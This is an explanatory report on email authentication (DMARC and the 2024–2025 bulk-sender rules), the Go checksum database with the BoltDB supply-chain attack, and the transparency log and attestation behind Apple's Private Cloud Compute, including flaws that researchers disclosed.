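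John Levine, an email consultant who later co-edited RFC 9989, found out when a member of his church's mailing list posted from her Yahoo account. Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself sent back a flood of refusals. On 7 April he posted a warning, *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's* (2014), to the mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. He pointed out that innocent subscribers at other providers would miss messages from Yahoo users and might lose their subscriptions because of the refusals.

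*DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (2014) gives a similar account from the operator of several small community lists. On almost all the lists, about a third of the addresses began rejecting mail from Yahoo users, and Yahoo's own mail administrators didn't know what was going on. The operator was also dealing with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Unlike Levine, this operator found Gmail was still delivering the messages.

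Yahoo said that the change affected about 30,000 sending services and that adapting to it was "not terribly difficult". Miles Fidelman, another list operator, quoted this statement on a forum for network operators and compared the change to an attack on his system. Laszlo (2014) replied that he didn't see the problem, since the providers refusing such messages had made clear that they didn't want them.

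Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) reports list operators' argument that lists had worked this way for decades, so a newer security measure should fit around them. Yahoo replied that a list shouldn't change someone's message and still present that person as the sender. Martijn Grooten, who wrote the article, sympathised with the operators but suspected that too few people used mailing lists for Yahoo to put them ahead of stopping widespread abuse. He also noted that very few spam filters checked DMARC at the time, so forged Yahoo mail probably still got through at many smaller providers.

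Yahoo kept the policy, and by October 2015 it was preparing to extend it to more of its domains. The lists adapted instead. Levine (2014), *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list*, explains that Levine had changed his own list software within days to replace a Yahoo user's From address with words such as "Address redacted", so that Yahoo's policy no longer applied. According to RFC 9989, all mailing list software now has a workaround of this kind. Some lists put their own address in the From line. Others turn bob@example.com into an address at the list's domain that still contains Bob's name and can forward replies to him.

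Rewriting the From address gets the mail delivered, but it hides the author's real address from readers and weakens the check. Liu and colleagues point out that a message with a rewritten address passes DMARC on behalf of the list, so if a forged message gets into the list, subscribers receive it with valid authentication. Developers have worked for a decade on methods that would let lists leave the From line unchanged, such as Authenticated Received Chain, but none is in wide use.

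### The bulk-sender rules of Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook.com

Yahoo's 2014 policy applied to mail with a Yahoo address in the From field. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. In October 2023 Google announced, with Yahoo's support, that it would set further requirements for mail arriving at Gmail from any domain.

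The new rules took effect in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to set up SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders must set up both, publish a DMARC record, and ensure that either the SPF or the DKIM domain aligns with the From line. They must also meet requirements unrelated to forgery, such as offering one-click unsubscribe for marketing mail. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) gives the bulk-sender threshold as 5,000 messages a day for both Gmail and Yahoo.

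Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with a rule for Outlook.com. Puneeth (2025), in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, limits it to Microsoft's consumer service, which includes Hotmail and Live addresses. The Gmail and Outlook.com rules are similar but not identical:

| | Gmail | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a bulk sender | A domain that sends close to 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours | A domain that sends more than 5,000 messages a day |
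| Recipients covered | Personal accounts | Personal accounts |
| Required checks | SPF and DKIM, with at least one aligned | SPF and DKIM must both pass, with at least one aligned |
| Weakest policy allowed | "None" | "None" |
| Forwarded and mailing-list mail | Exempt from alignment | No exemption listed |

Only messages to the provider's own personal accounts count towards the threshold. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that messages from a domain and its subdomains count together, so a shop that sends 2,500 messages from its main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain on the same day is a bulk sender. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

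The rules don't cover mail to organisations that pay Google or Microsoft to run their email, which is a large gap. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found that in July 2026 Google's and Microsoft's business services received the mail for 38.6% of the million most popular domains that accept mail. A forged invoice sent to a company's accounts department would often go to such an address.

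The threshold leaves another gap because Google requires alignment only of bulk senders. Someone who forges Ana's address in 50 messages to Gmail users can meet Google's authentication requirement with SPF or DKIM for his own domain. Whether Gmail delivers the messages then depends on Ana's DMARC policy and Gmail's other filters.

Google introduced its penalties gradually, and gave established bulk senders more time than domains that reached the threshold later. In November 2025 it began to enforce the rules more strictly, with both temporary and permanent refusals. If a message fails SPF, DKIM or alignment, Google can now refuse it temporarily or permanently, or send it to spam. Google is less clear about the penalty for a missing DMARC record. Its table of penalties mentions only the loss of help with delivery problems, but its list of error codes includes a temporary refusal for this fault.

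Microsoft's pages also differ on how it treats failing messages. *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* states that they go to the junk folder first and that Microsoft may later refuse them if the sender doesn't fix the problem. *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* states that Microsoft already refuses them and doesn't mention the junk folder. Microsoft changed the penalty on 29 April 2025, less than a week before the rule took effect, which may explain the difference.

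These rules mostly burden businesses that send a lot of mail. Such a business can usually fix the problem itself by correcting its DNS records and mail servers, and it has a strong reason to do so because it needs to reach its Gmail readers. In 2014 the list operators couldn't change Yahoo's policy or how Gmail and Comcast responded to it.

### RFC 9989 and the sender's request

The IETF published RFC 9989 in May 2026 to replace the 2015 version of DMARC. Section 5.4 says that receivers "SHOULD NOT" reject messages solely because the sender's domain has a "reject" policy. Section 7.4 is stricter and says they "MUST NOT", which section 8 repeats as a condition of full participation in DMARC. In IETF standards, "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions for good reasons, while "MUST NOT" is an absolute prohibition.

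Under Section 7.4, receivers should instead consider other evidence, such as the content of the message and the pattern of properly authenticated mail from the same domain. If they have no other evidence, they must treat a "reject" policy as "quarantine". At worst, Ana's announcement to the photography list would then land in Ben's spam folder, and Ben would keep his subscription.

Under their own bulk-sender rules, Gmail and Outlook.com refuse mail that fails authentication. Section 7.4 does not prohibit this, because it covers only requests from the domain's owner. Ben's provider is not supposed to refuse a message merely because Ana requests it in her policy. If a shop sends 10,000 newsletters to Gmail users without a valid DKIM signature, Google can refuse them even if the shop's DMARC policy is "none". The standard leaves the final decision on any message to the receiver, who may refuse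 even mail that passes DMARC.

Google's exemption for forwarded and mailing-list messages also brings its bulk rule closer to the standard, because section 7.4 is meant to protect these messages. But Google says it typically handles mail that fails DMARC according to the domain owner's policy, although it describes the failure as one of several factors. If Gmail refused Ana's list message solely because of her policy, it would violate section 7.4. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight Gmail gave the other factors.

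RFC 9989 also advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish "reject", the policy Yahoo adopted in 2014. A domain that wants to publish it anyway should first spend at least a month on "none" and just as long on "quarantine", and compare the results.

Herr and Levine write that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, that few organisations consider how their policies affect it, and that the new advice is unlikely to change this. The IETF cannot punish a provider that ignores the standard.

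### How providers treat failing mail

Before the bulk-sender rules existed, Liu and colleagues tested how providers responded to the different DMARC policies. They opened accounts with 16 email providers, set up lists on four mailing-list services, and registered three domains that differed only in their DMARC policy. Because providers are suspicious of new domains, they first exchanged legitimate mail with every account. They then sent genuine and forged messages through each combination of forwarding service and recipient, and recorded whether each message reached the inbox, went to spam or was refused.

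Five providers (Outlook, Fastmail, GMX, Inbox.lv and Pobox) put messages in the spam folder when the domain's policy was "reject". In one test, Outlook accepted a message forged to look as if it came from the US State Department and marked it as junk. The researchers treated this as a weakness, because the old standard suggested refusing such mail and because a recipient can still open the spam folder and believe the message. RFC 9989 requires receivers to treat such mail this way by default when they have no other evidence.

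Some providers were stricter than the domain owner had asked. Outlook sent failing messages to spam even when the policy was "none". Gmail and two others delivered them but showed a warning.

Every provider also let users override DMARC, usually by approving a domain. Yahoo allowed this only for domains with a policy of "none". Gmail and five others also allowed it for "quarantine", but not for "reject". Fastmail, GMX, Inbox.lv and Pobox allowed it for any domain. An attacker could approve a domain in his own account, then use that account to forward forged mail to other people. The designers presumably thought that users who approved a domain would put only their own mailboxes at risk.

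Gmail, Outlook and Mail.ru also checked mail less strictly when another large provider had forwarded it. This helps with legitimate forwarding, and RFC 9989 now calls for a similar allowance. The researchers showed that attackers could exploit the looser checks to put forged messages in a Gmail inbox without a warning. A provider that relaxes its checks for forwarded mail therefore needs another way to recognise forgeries.

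### What domain owners publish

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) checked 12,823,598 domains for SPF and DMARC records, using data from January to May 2023. Of these domains, 56.5% had an SPF record but only 13.6% had a DMARC record. Among the million most popular domains, the figures were 60.2% and 22.6%.

Many of the SPF lists were too broad to be much use. Of the domains with an SPF record, 34.7% allowed more than 100,000 internet addresses to send their mail. Most of these domains had included the list of a large email or hosting company, as such companies tell their customers to do. An attacker who can send from an address on that list may pass SPF for every domain that includes it. If he also puts one of those domains in the From line, the message is aligned and passes DMARC too. Large providers try to prevent this by stopping customers from using one another's email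 addresses. The group that wrote RFC 9989 discussed removing SPF from DMARC but couldn't agree.

Another 2.9% of the SPF records contained errors. The researchers sent nearly 112,000 emails to the operators of most of the faulty domains. Two weeks later, about 3.3% of the errors were gone. The operators had little reason to hurry, since a faulty record often causes no visible problem until a receiver starts refusing mail because of it.

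Newer surveys show that many more domains now have DMARC records, but a large share of owners still publish a policy of "none". In EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), the share of the 1.8 million most popular domains with valid records rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. Länge and colleagues checked the top 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. Berezin analysed the top million on 18 July 2026, and Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports a scan from 14 August 2026.

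| Survey | Domains | Date | With a DMARC record | Share of those asking for quarantine or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | Top 100,000 | April 2025 | 55.6% | 48.8% |
| EasyDMARC | Top 1.8 million | Early 2026 | 52.1% | 44.0% |
| Berezin | Top million | July 2026 | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| Chenard | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | August 2026 | 58.1% | 64.0% |

Chenard's last figure is much higher than the others, perhaps partly because Länge and colleagues counted a domain as unprotected if its policy for subdomains was "none", even when its main policy was stricter. With that subdomain policy, a fraudster could invent an address at a subdomain such as support.example.com. EasyDMARC and Chenard's company, Palisade, both work commercially on email authentication, but anyone can check such counts against the public DNS.

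Länge and colleagues found that only 26.7% of valid DMARC records in April 2025 had a policy of rejecting every failing message. The share of the domains with a DMARC record rose slowly over the eight months studied, from 55.6% to 58.4%, and 89% of the domains kept the same kind of configuration throughout.

Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules led many domain owners to publish a record without requesting enforcement. The share requesting enforcement fell by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. The most common record, identical at 58,064 domains, contains only a version number and the policy "none". It gives no address for reports, so the owner can't use it to find out which mail fails. These owners technically meet Gmail's requirement, since Google asks only that a record exist.

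However, a policy of "none" doesn't exempt a domain's mail from the bulk rules. If the domain is a bulk sender, Gmail can still refuse messages that aren't aligned. These surveys therefore show what owners ask for, but not how much forged mail providers refuse.

### How much unauthenticated mail remains

Google has given some figures for the effect of its 2024 rules. DMARC Report, an industry website, credits it with two: a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail inboxes, and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages sent in 2024. If both figures use the same baseline, they imply how much remained:

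- before the rules: 265 billion ÷ 0.65 ≈ 408 billion
- after the rules: 408 billion − 265 billion ≈ 143 billion

That would still be about 390 million messages a day. The baselines may differ, though, because one figure is for messages that reached inboxes and the other for messages sent.

The fall is also hard to interpret as a fall in fraud, because the count drops just as much when a legitimate shop starts signing its newsletters as when a criminal gives up. Unauthenticated messages seem to have been a small part of the problem anyway. According to Kumaran, Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, while 408 billion unauthenticated messages a year is only about 1.1 billion a day. Unless Google leaves most blocked messages out of its count of unauthenticated mail, most spam was already validly authenticated.

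### Lookalike domains and other mail that passes

Spammers can authenticate their mail because DMARC only tests whether a message has permission to use the domain in its From line. A fraudster can register phototoo1s.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and set up SPF, DKIM and a "reject" policy for it. His messages then pass every check because they do come from his domain, so Ben has to notice the wrong character himself.

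He may not even see the address. Many mail programs display the sender's name prominently, and DMARC doesn't check it, so a message from an unrelated domain can use the name "Ana, Photo Tools" and still pass. After Yahoo's change, the criminals who forged Yahoo addresses in 2014 could still have sent mail under the name of a victim's friend from a domain of their own.

DMARC also doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign. If a company's server lets an employee write any name there, a message from the employee can appear to come from the chief executive, and DMARC will pass it. Mail from an account that someone has broken into will pass too, because the company's own server sends and signs it.

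Providers look for these kinds of fraud with other tools, including content filters, users' spam reports and each domain's sending history. Authentication makes that history more reliable because providers can exclude forged mail from it. A newly registered lookalike domain has no history, which is one reason Gmail and Outlook often treat mail from new domains as spam until recipients have interacted with it.

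## The Go checksum database

A domain's owner has to publish records before anyone can authenticate its mail, and many owners still haven't. The Go checksum database avoids this problem for code written in Go, a programming language developed at Google. Go's download tool, the go command, refuses public code whose hash disagrees with its entry in the database, which is a public log. Authors don't have to sign or register their code, because the log's server adds an entry the first time anyone requests it.

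The relying party is the developer's own computer. Developers want the same code as everyone else, so they have little reason to evade the check, although they can turn it off with one setting.

### Modules and the first-download problem

A Go module is a collection of code that other programs can reuse, published in numbered versions. A module's name is also its address, so anyone can find github.com/example/mod on GitHub. Authors don't upload modules to a central registry. They release version 1.2.3 by attaching the tag "v1.2.3" to one state of the code, and can later move that tag to different code.

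The go command records the hash of each module a program uses in a file called go.sum. If the code behind a version later changes, its hash no longer matches and the build stops. But the first time a developer downloads a module, go.sum has no hash to compare it with. *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched* (Hockman, 2019) points out that a malicious server could send one developer altered code, and the go command would record the altered code's hash as correct.

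*Proposal: Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) calls for what is in effect one go.sum file covering all public modules. It defines a correct download as the same code everyone else downloads. The go command can check this without knowing who wrote the code, so authors don't need keys. The rule also prevents authors from changing a version after somebody has used it.

### One download, step by step

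Ana now publishes her photo-renaming code as a Go module, and Ben wants to use version 1.2.0 in a program of his own. The *Go Modules Reference* describes what happens:

1. Ben's computer downloads the module as a ZIP file. By default the file comes from Google's module mirror, a server that keeps copies of public modules.
2. The go command computes a hash from the names and contents of the files inside.
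3. It looks for this version in Ben's go.sum. If it found a line there, it would compare the two hashes and wouldn't need the database. Ben has never used Ana's module, so there is no line.
4. It requests the entry from the checksum database. If nobody has requested version 1.2.0 before, the database's server first fetches the code from Ana's repository and logs its hash. The reply contains the entry, its position in the log and a signed top hash.
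5. The go command checks an inclusion proof for the entry. It also checks that the log still contains everything that was there when Ben's computer last looked.
6. If the log's hash matches the download, the go command adds it to go.sum and keeps the module. If not, it reports a security error and deletes the download.

This is stricter than Chrome's check on certificates, which relies on log operators' signed promises. The go command can wait for the proof because developers add modules much less often than people open web pages.

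### How Google could cheat, and who would notice

Google runs the database, so an intruder there could try to give Ben a false hash. Cox and Valsorda never seriously considered a single server that simply signs each hash, because an intruder could send one victim a false hash with little risk of discovery. They also rejected having three or five organisations vote on each hash, because it would cost more and an attacker who controlled a majority could still go unnoticed.

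With a transparency log, the intruder can either put the false hash in the real log, where Ana or an auditor can find it, or show Ben a separate, forked log. Ben's computer remembers the last top hash it saw, so the intruder would have to keep showing him the fork and never show it to anyone else. If any computer received top hashes from both logs, its go command would stop with an error, and the two signed hashes would prove that the database had signed conflicting logs.

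Someone still has to audit the log. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), Ayer describes an auditing service he has run since 2020. The service checks that the log is consistent and never lists two hashes for the same version.

Since Go 1.21 the log has also covered Go's toolchains, the programs that turn source code into software. The go command can download and run a newer toolchain automatically, so a malicious one would be especially dangerous. Ayer's service rebuilds each toolchain from source and compares the result with the log. By October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since the change. He warns that the log and the reproducible builds are useless unless someone does this checking, and that Google's own checks don't help anyone who distrusts Google.

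### Why authors didn't have to act

Cox turned the check on by default in the development version of Go in May 2019. At first the go command displayed the new settings but ignored them, and he fixed this the next day (Cox 2019, *go get defaulting to proxy.golang.org and sum.golang.org*). Ordinary users got the check with Go 1.13 that September.

After that, the database covered a module as soon as one person downloaded it with the check on, even if its author had never heard of the database. On Docker Hub, by contrast, publishers had to choose to sign, and very few did.

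Valsorda argues in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that logging hashes is far more practical than asking authors to manage keys and about as secure, because authors can compare the logged hash with their own code. But they have to make that comparison, and it catches only some attacks. If an attacker takes over an author's GitHub account and releases a new version, the database will log it like any other, whereas a signing key stored elsewhere might have prevented the release.

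Because logging is automatic, the database also doesn't exclude any publisher. Chrome can refuse a certificate because nobody logged it, but the Go database adds a public module when someone requests it. The go command therefore refuses public code only when it differs from what the log recorded, or when the check fails.

The cause is often an honest author who has moved a tag. In *go.sum security error*, Chubin (2021) asked for help with a module that the go command kept rejecting. Jay Conrod replied that the error was correct, because the author had apparently tagged version 1.1.1 and then moved the tag to different code. The author could have prevented Chubin's build failure by releasing the change under a new version number. Another respondent suggested exempting the module from the check as a temporary, insecure workaround.

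Such users see an error message like the one in *Golang checksum error*, which begins with "SECURITY ERROR" and warns that someone may have replaced the code on the original server. The go command can't distinguish an attack from a careless release, because the code has changed in both cases.

### Failing closed, and the exemptions

If the database can't supply an entry, the go command fails closed, meaning it rejects the module. Cox and Valsorda chose this because an attacker could otherwise block traffic to the database and get any code accepted. Chrome and Google's Binary Authorization both fail open, but an outage would do more harm if they failed closed. When the Go database is down, a developer can't add a new module that needs a lookup, but can still build with modules already in go.sum, and finished programs keep running.

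The rule causes trouble for private code. Google's server can't fetch a company's internal modules, so every lookup for one fails until the company exempts it. Developers control this with several settings:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| GOPRIVATE | The listed modules bypass both the mirror and the database |
| GONOSUMDB | The listed modules bypass the database only |
| GONOPROXY | The listed modules bypass the mirror only |
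| GOPROXY=direct | All modules come from their authors' servers, and the go command still checks them |
| GOSUMDB=off | The go command accepts any module that isn't already in go.sum |

The first three settings accept patterns, so a careless one can exempt many more modules than intended. Adding github.com/* to GOPRIVATE, for example, would remove the check from every public module on GitHub. Even with GOSUMDB=off, the go command still requires a lookup for toolchains, with narrow exceptions such as local testing, according to a comment in Go's source code.

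The go command was designed to fail closed, but it did not always do so. Go (2026) describes a flaw that affected people who used an untrusted proxy, a server that supplies modules in place of Google's mirror. A proxy can also relay the checksum database's replies. It can't forge a logged hash because the database signs the log, but it could send an empty reply or one about a different module. The go command then found no hash that disagreed with the download, so it wrongly accepted the module.

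A malicious proxy could therefore have supplied an altered module, or an altered toolchain that the go command would run. The flaw broke Cox and Valsorda's promise that developers could use any proxy without losing security. Go versions 1.25.10 and 1.26.3 fixed the flaw, but an altered module's hash could already be in a developer's go.sum file, which the go command trusts. Go's security team advises anyone who used an untrusted proxy to delete that file and check every module again.

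### The privacy objection

To look up a module, the go command sends its name and version to Google. Some developers objected when Go 1.13 made this the default. One, quoted in InfoQ's *Go 1.13 Brings Centralized Module Mirror Proxy and Checksum Database* (2019), complained that in 23 years of programming no other language had reported his usage to its authors. Others noted that developers who had turned the services off might not notice that they were on again on a new machine. DeVault's *proxy.golang.org allows many Go packages to be silently broken* (2021) lists the loss of privacy and extra work for people on internal networks among the mirror's drawbacks.

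Private module names are more sensitive because they can reveal unannounced products. Cox and Valsorda argue that failing closed limits the leak, since the build stops and the developer has to fix the settings. But Google has received the first name by then. According to Go's page about the services, Google doesn't publish failed requests and keeps them only in internal logs. In *Your Privacy* (2019), Google promises to delete IP addresses and other identifying data from the logs within 30 days.

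Cox and Valsorda considered having the go command send a hash of the module's name instead. The database could match the hashes of public names it already knew, while private names would stay hidden. But someone, most likely the module's author, would first have had to announce each new public module by name. That would have given up some of the convenience of working without authors' help, and they left the idea out of the proposal.

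The go command limits what it reveals about a developer's use of public modules by contacting the database only when the developer adds or updates one. For more privacy, developers can use a proxy that relays lookups and stores the answers, so that Google sees the proxy's requests instead of each developer's. An organisation could also download the whole database and look up hashes locally. At 200 bytes for each module version, even 100 million versions would take only 20 GB. A company's proxy could manage that, but it would be wasteful for a single developer. In 2019 the database would have held about 3 million versions, so a developer whose program used 100 modules would have downloaded 30,000 times more than they needed.

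The Linux distribution Fedora changed Go's default settings. Ryan (2020) asked in *Fedora golang sets non-default value for GOPROXY* whether Fedora had meant to bypass Google's mirror, and Jakub Čajka replied that the change was intentional and protected users' privacy. Fedora also sets GOSUMDB to "off", so its users go back to trusting the first download unless they change the setting. Relaying lookups through a proxy could have kept the check and much of the privacy, but would have required someone to run the proxy.

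### The BoltDB imitation

In February 2025 the security company Socket disclosed a malicious copy of BoltDB, a database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. The real module is at github.com/boltdb/bolt, and the attacker used the similar name github.com/boltdb-go/bolt (Boychenko, *Go Supply Chain Attack*, 2025). The copy contained BoltDB's usual functions, but it also connected to the attacker's server and ran any command it received.

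The attacker published version 1.3.1 in November 2021. Once Google's mirror had stored it, he moved the tag on GitHub to harmless code. After that, anyone who reviewed the version on GitHub saw nothing wrong, while developers who installed it still got the malicious code from the mirror. The attack went undetected for more than three years.

The checksum database worked as designed. Every developer who installed the module received the same malicious code, and its hash matched the log. If Ben had downloaded the harmless code directly from GitHub, the go command would have refused it because its hash would not have matched the log.

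Boychenko describes the attack as an abuse of the mirror's permanent storage, although he considers it a net benefit that nobody can change a published version. Valsorda blames the way people review code. GitHub shows whatever the tag points to now, which may not be what the go command installs, so he advises developers to read the copy that the go command downloads. Following this advice would have exposed the mismatch. But the mirror did help the attacker, because without its copy new users would have got an error instead of the malicious code.

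Google had removed the module from the mirror by 7 February, three days after Socket's report, according to TechRadar's *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online*. GitHub no longer hosted it either. The hash stays in the append-only log, so a copy from another proxy would still pass the check. Developers have to learn of the danger elsewhere, for example from Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025), which lists every version of the module as malicious.

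A module author who publishes a mistake can mark the version as retracted, which hides it from the go command's version lists, but the mirror may keep supplying it to programs that already depend on it.

Outsiders could at least have found the BoltDB imitation earlier, because Google publishes a feed of new module versions as they reach the mirror. Anyone could have taken the module's name from the feed, downloaded the same bytes as its victims and examined them. Apple publishes no list of the Mac software it has notarized.

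## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: devices that refuse unlogged AI servers

An iPhone can run small AI models itself, but some tasks need a larger model in a data centre. Apple handles these on Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of servers announced in June 2024 and released that October, according to Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Before an iPhone, iPad or Mac sends PCC a request, it checks that the server's software appears in a public transparency log. If the software isn't in the log, the device doesn't send the request.

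The relying party is the user's device, and the artifact is the software on a distant server. The device must check that software before the server can read any of the user's data, because it can't take back an email that the server has already read. Go's download tool, by contrast, can check a module after fetching it and delete it if the hash is wrong.

Apple needed such a check because an AI server has to decrypt a request to answer it, whereas a messaging company can pass along messages it can't decrypt. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that users of an ordinary AI service have to take the operator's word that it doesn't keep their requests. Outsiders can't see which software the servers run, so a new version could start recording requests without their noticing.

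### One request, from the log to the reply

Suppose Ben asks his phone to summarise a long email from Ana. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Apple's devices use PCC to summarise an email, though not to proofread a text. The device makes this choice in the background without telling the user. Apple's part of the work begins before Ben asks for anything:

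1. Apple builds a release of the server software and computes its measurement, a set of hashes that covers all the code. It publishes the measurement in an append-only log.
2. A server starts up with that release. Its Secure Enclave, a part of the chip that guards keys, loads a list of approved code signed by Apple. The server can run only code on the list, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
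3. Ben asks for his summary. His phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and PCC never sees the address.
4. PCC offers the phone several servers. Each one provides a hardware-signed remote attestation of its software, tied to a public key that the phone can use to encrypt data for that server.
5. The phone checks that Apple has certified each server's hardware and that the measurement in the attestation matches a release in the log.
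6. The phone encrypts the request and then encrypts the key to it separately for each server that passed.
7. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes Ben's data.

Suppose PCC offers three servers. The first runs a logged release, the second runs a test version that Apple never logged, and the third has no valid certificate for its hardware. Ben's phone encrypts the key only for the first. If a fault then sent his request to the second server, that server couldn't decrypt it.

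The match with the log protects Ben only if the logged software handles his email as Apple promises. Mortensen says the design removes abilities instead of forbidding their use. A rule against logging in to a server would still leave administrators able to do it, so Apple left the remote login tools out of the software. It also left out general-purpose logging, and a server can send out only records that Apple has specified in advance. The server encrypts its data storage with random keys that it discards at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

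Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might physically break into a few servers. It photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine and checks them again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Because requests arrive without the user's name or internet address, an attacker who controlled one server would have no easy way to steer a particular user's requests to it.

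### When no server qualifies

The check fails closed, so a device won't send data to a server it can't validate. Apple's announcement doesn't describe what the user would then see. In the closest observed case, Dittmar and colleagues made a device use expired access tokens. The request failed, and a message appeared saying the service was currently unavailable. Ben would probably see something similar if every server were unlogged, but the researchers altered the device's tokens and not the servers' software, so they didn't test this.

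A message like that wouldn't tell Ben whether Apple had a routine fault or his phone had refused a suspicious server. Apple's announcement doesn't mention an override either. Without the summary, Ben has to read the email himself, which is a small loss compared with a missed message or a website that nobody can open.

Failing closed is also easier for Apple than it would be for Chrome or Gmail. Chrome has to work with logs and certificate authorities that other companies run, and Gmail has to work with mail servers all over the world. Apple runs the log and approves the servers' software, so a legitimate server should almost never be missing from the log. If one is, Apple's own feature stops working, and Apple can correct the mistake.

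### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of its log entry, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a "virtual research environment" that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download and start a release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it behaves.

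Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the program on users' devices that enforces the log check. It pays outsiders who find flaws. The top reward is $1 million for a remote attack that can run any code on a server, with whatever privileges the attacker chooses. Apple separately offers up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation doesn't cover.

But researchers can't rebuild the server software from source and compare the result with the log, the way Ayer does for Go's toolchains. Apple hasn't released all the source, and its builds aren't reproducible, so the same source wouldn't necessarily produce identical files. Researchers instead have to work out what the compiled programs do, and Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple has removed the names that would make this easier.

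That work is essential because, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out, remote attestation certifies only which exact program a machine is running. A phone would accept a logged release that contained a flaw, or a hidden function that copied requests, as readily as any other.

### What researchers have found

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the protocol Apple describes. They also sent PCC more than 40,000 requests and found that its answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with the servers deleting everything, but a server that kept copies and never used them would give the same answers.

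Most of the problems they found concern the tokens that show a device is entitled to use PCC. Each device holds a long-lived token and uses it to obtain batches of single-use tokens, one for each request. The researchers found that:

- a "single-use" token worked between two and five times;
- the servers accepted a single-use token together with a long-lived token from a different device, although Apple's documentation said that they checked whether the two belonged together;
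- the servers didn't check the signature on the long-lived token, although Apple's published source code contains that check;
- a server that handles requests could tell which ones came from the same long-lived token, and so link them to one another.

None of these flaws lets a phone send data to an unlogged server, and an outsider still needs a valid single-use token to get an answer. The unchecked signature is the most informative flaw, because someone who had read only the source code would have concluded that the servers check it. The team reported all its findings to Apple before publication. According to the slides for the team's conference talk, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

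Another researcher found a gap in what the attestation covered. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that an attacker could have placed files on a server during startup, and that these files could have changed how the approved software behaved. The attestation measured the software but not the files, so an altered server would have looked the same as a clean one. In the research environment, the researcher used the flaw to redirect technical records about requests, such as their length and timing, to another machine.

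Apple paid $150,000 for the report. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the public record of the flaw, lists the fix as better checking of file paths in release 5E290.3 and doesn't mention any change to what the attestation measures. The case counts partly in Apple's favour, because the researcher found the flaw with tools and software that Apple had published. But until then, phones had been accepting servers based on an attestation that missed something important.

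### Gemini models and Google's data centres

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In their joint statement, published by Google (2026), the companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on PCC. At that time PCC consisted only of servers with Apple's chips in Apple's data centres.

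MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026), summarising a report in The Information, said in March that PCC servers took longer to update than other servers and that their chips, designed for consumer devices, weren't well suited to running models as large as Gemini. On 8 June Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google's data centres, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported.

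The Gemini agreement changed where some requests run. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software on the user's behalf, go to machines in Google Cloud with Nvidia graphics chips and Intel processors. PCC also still runs on Apple's own chips. Apple approves all the software in both places, and its devices refuse any server running software it hasn't approved.

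Google's machines need an extra layer of protection because Google, not Apple, physically controls them. They use confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that the software managing the machine can't read it. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains that the processor also measures the program when it starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Attackers with physical access to a machine have defeated such protections. Chip makers generally reply that their products don't promise to resist physical attacks, although Intel has announced a scheme that addresses them, according to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*.

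Apple added a second record for these machines, an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. For any component whose compromise could leak users' data, the attestation must also rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be enough to fake an approved server. But *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that users now have to trust more companies, firmware and supply chains than when Apple made everything.

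Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), of Google, wrote on 11 June that the new platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. But Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would reach its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview period, so the earliest requests there probably had weaker protection than the finished design provides.

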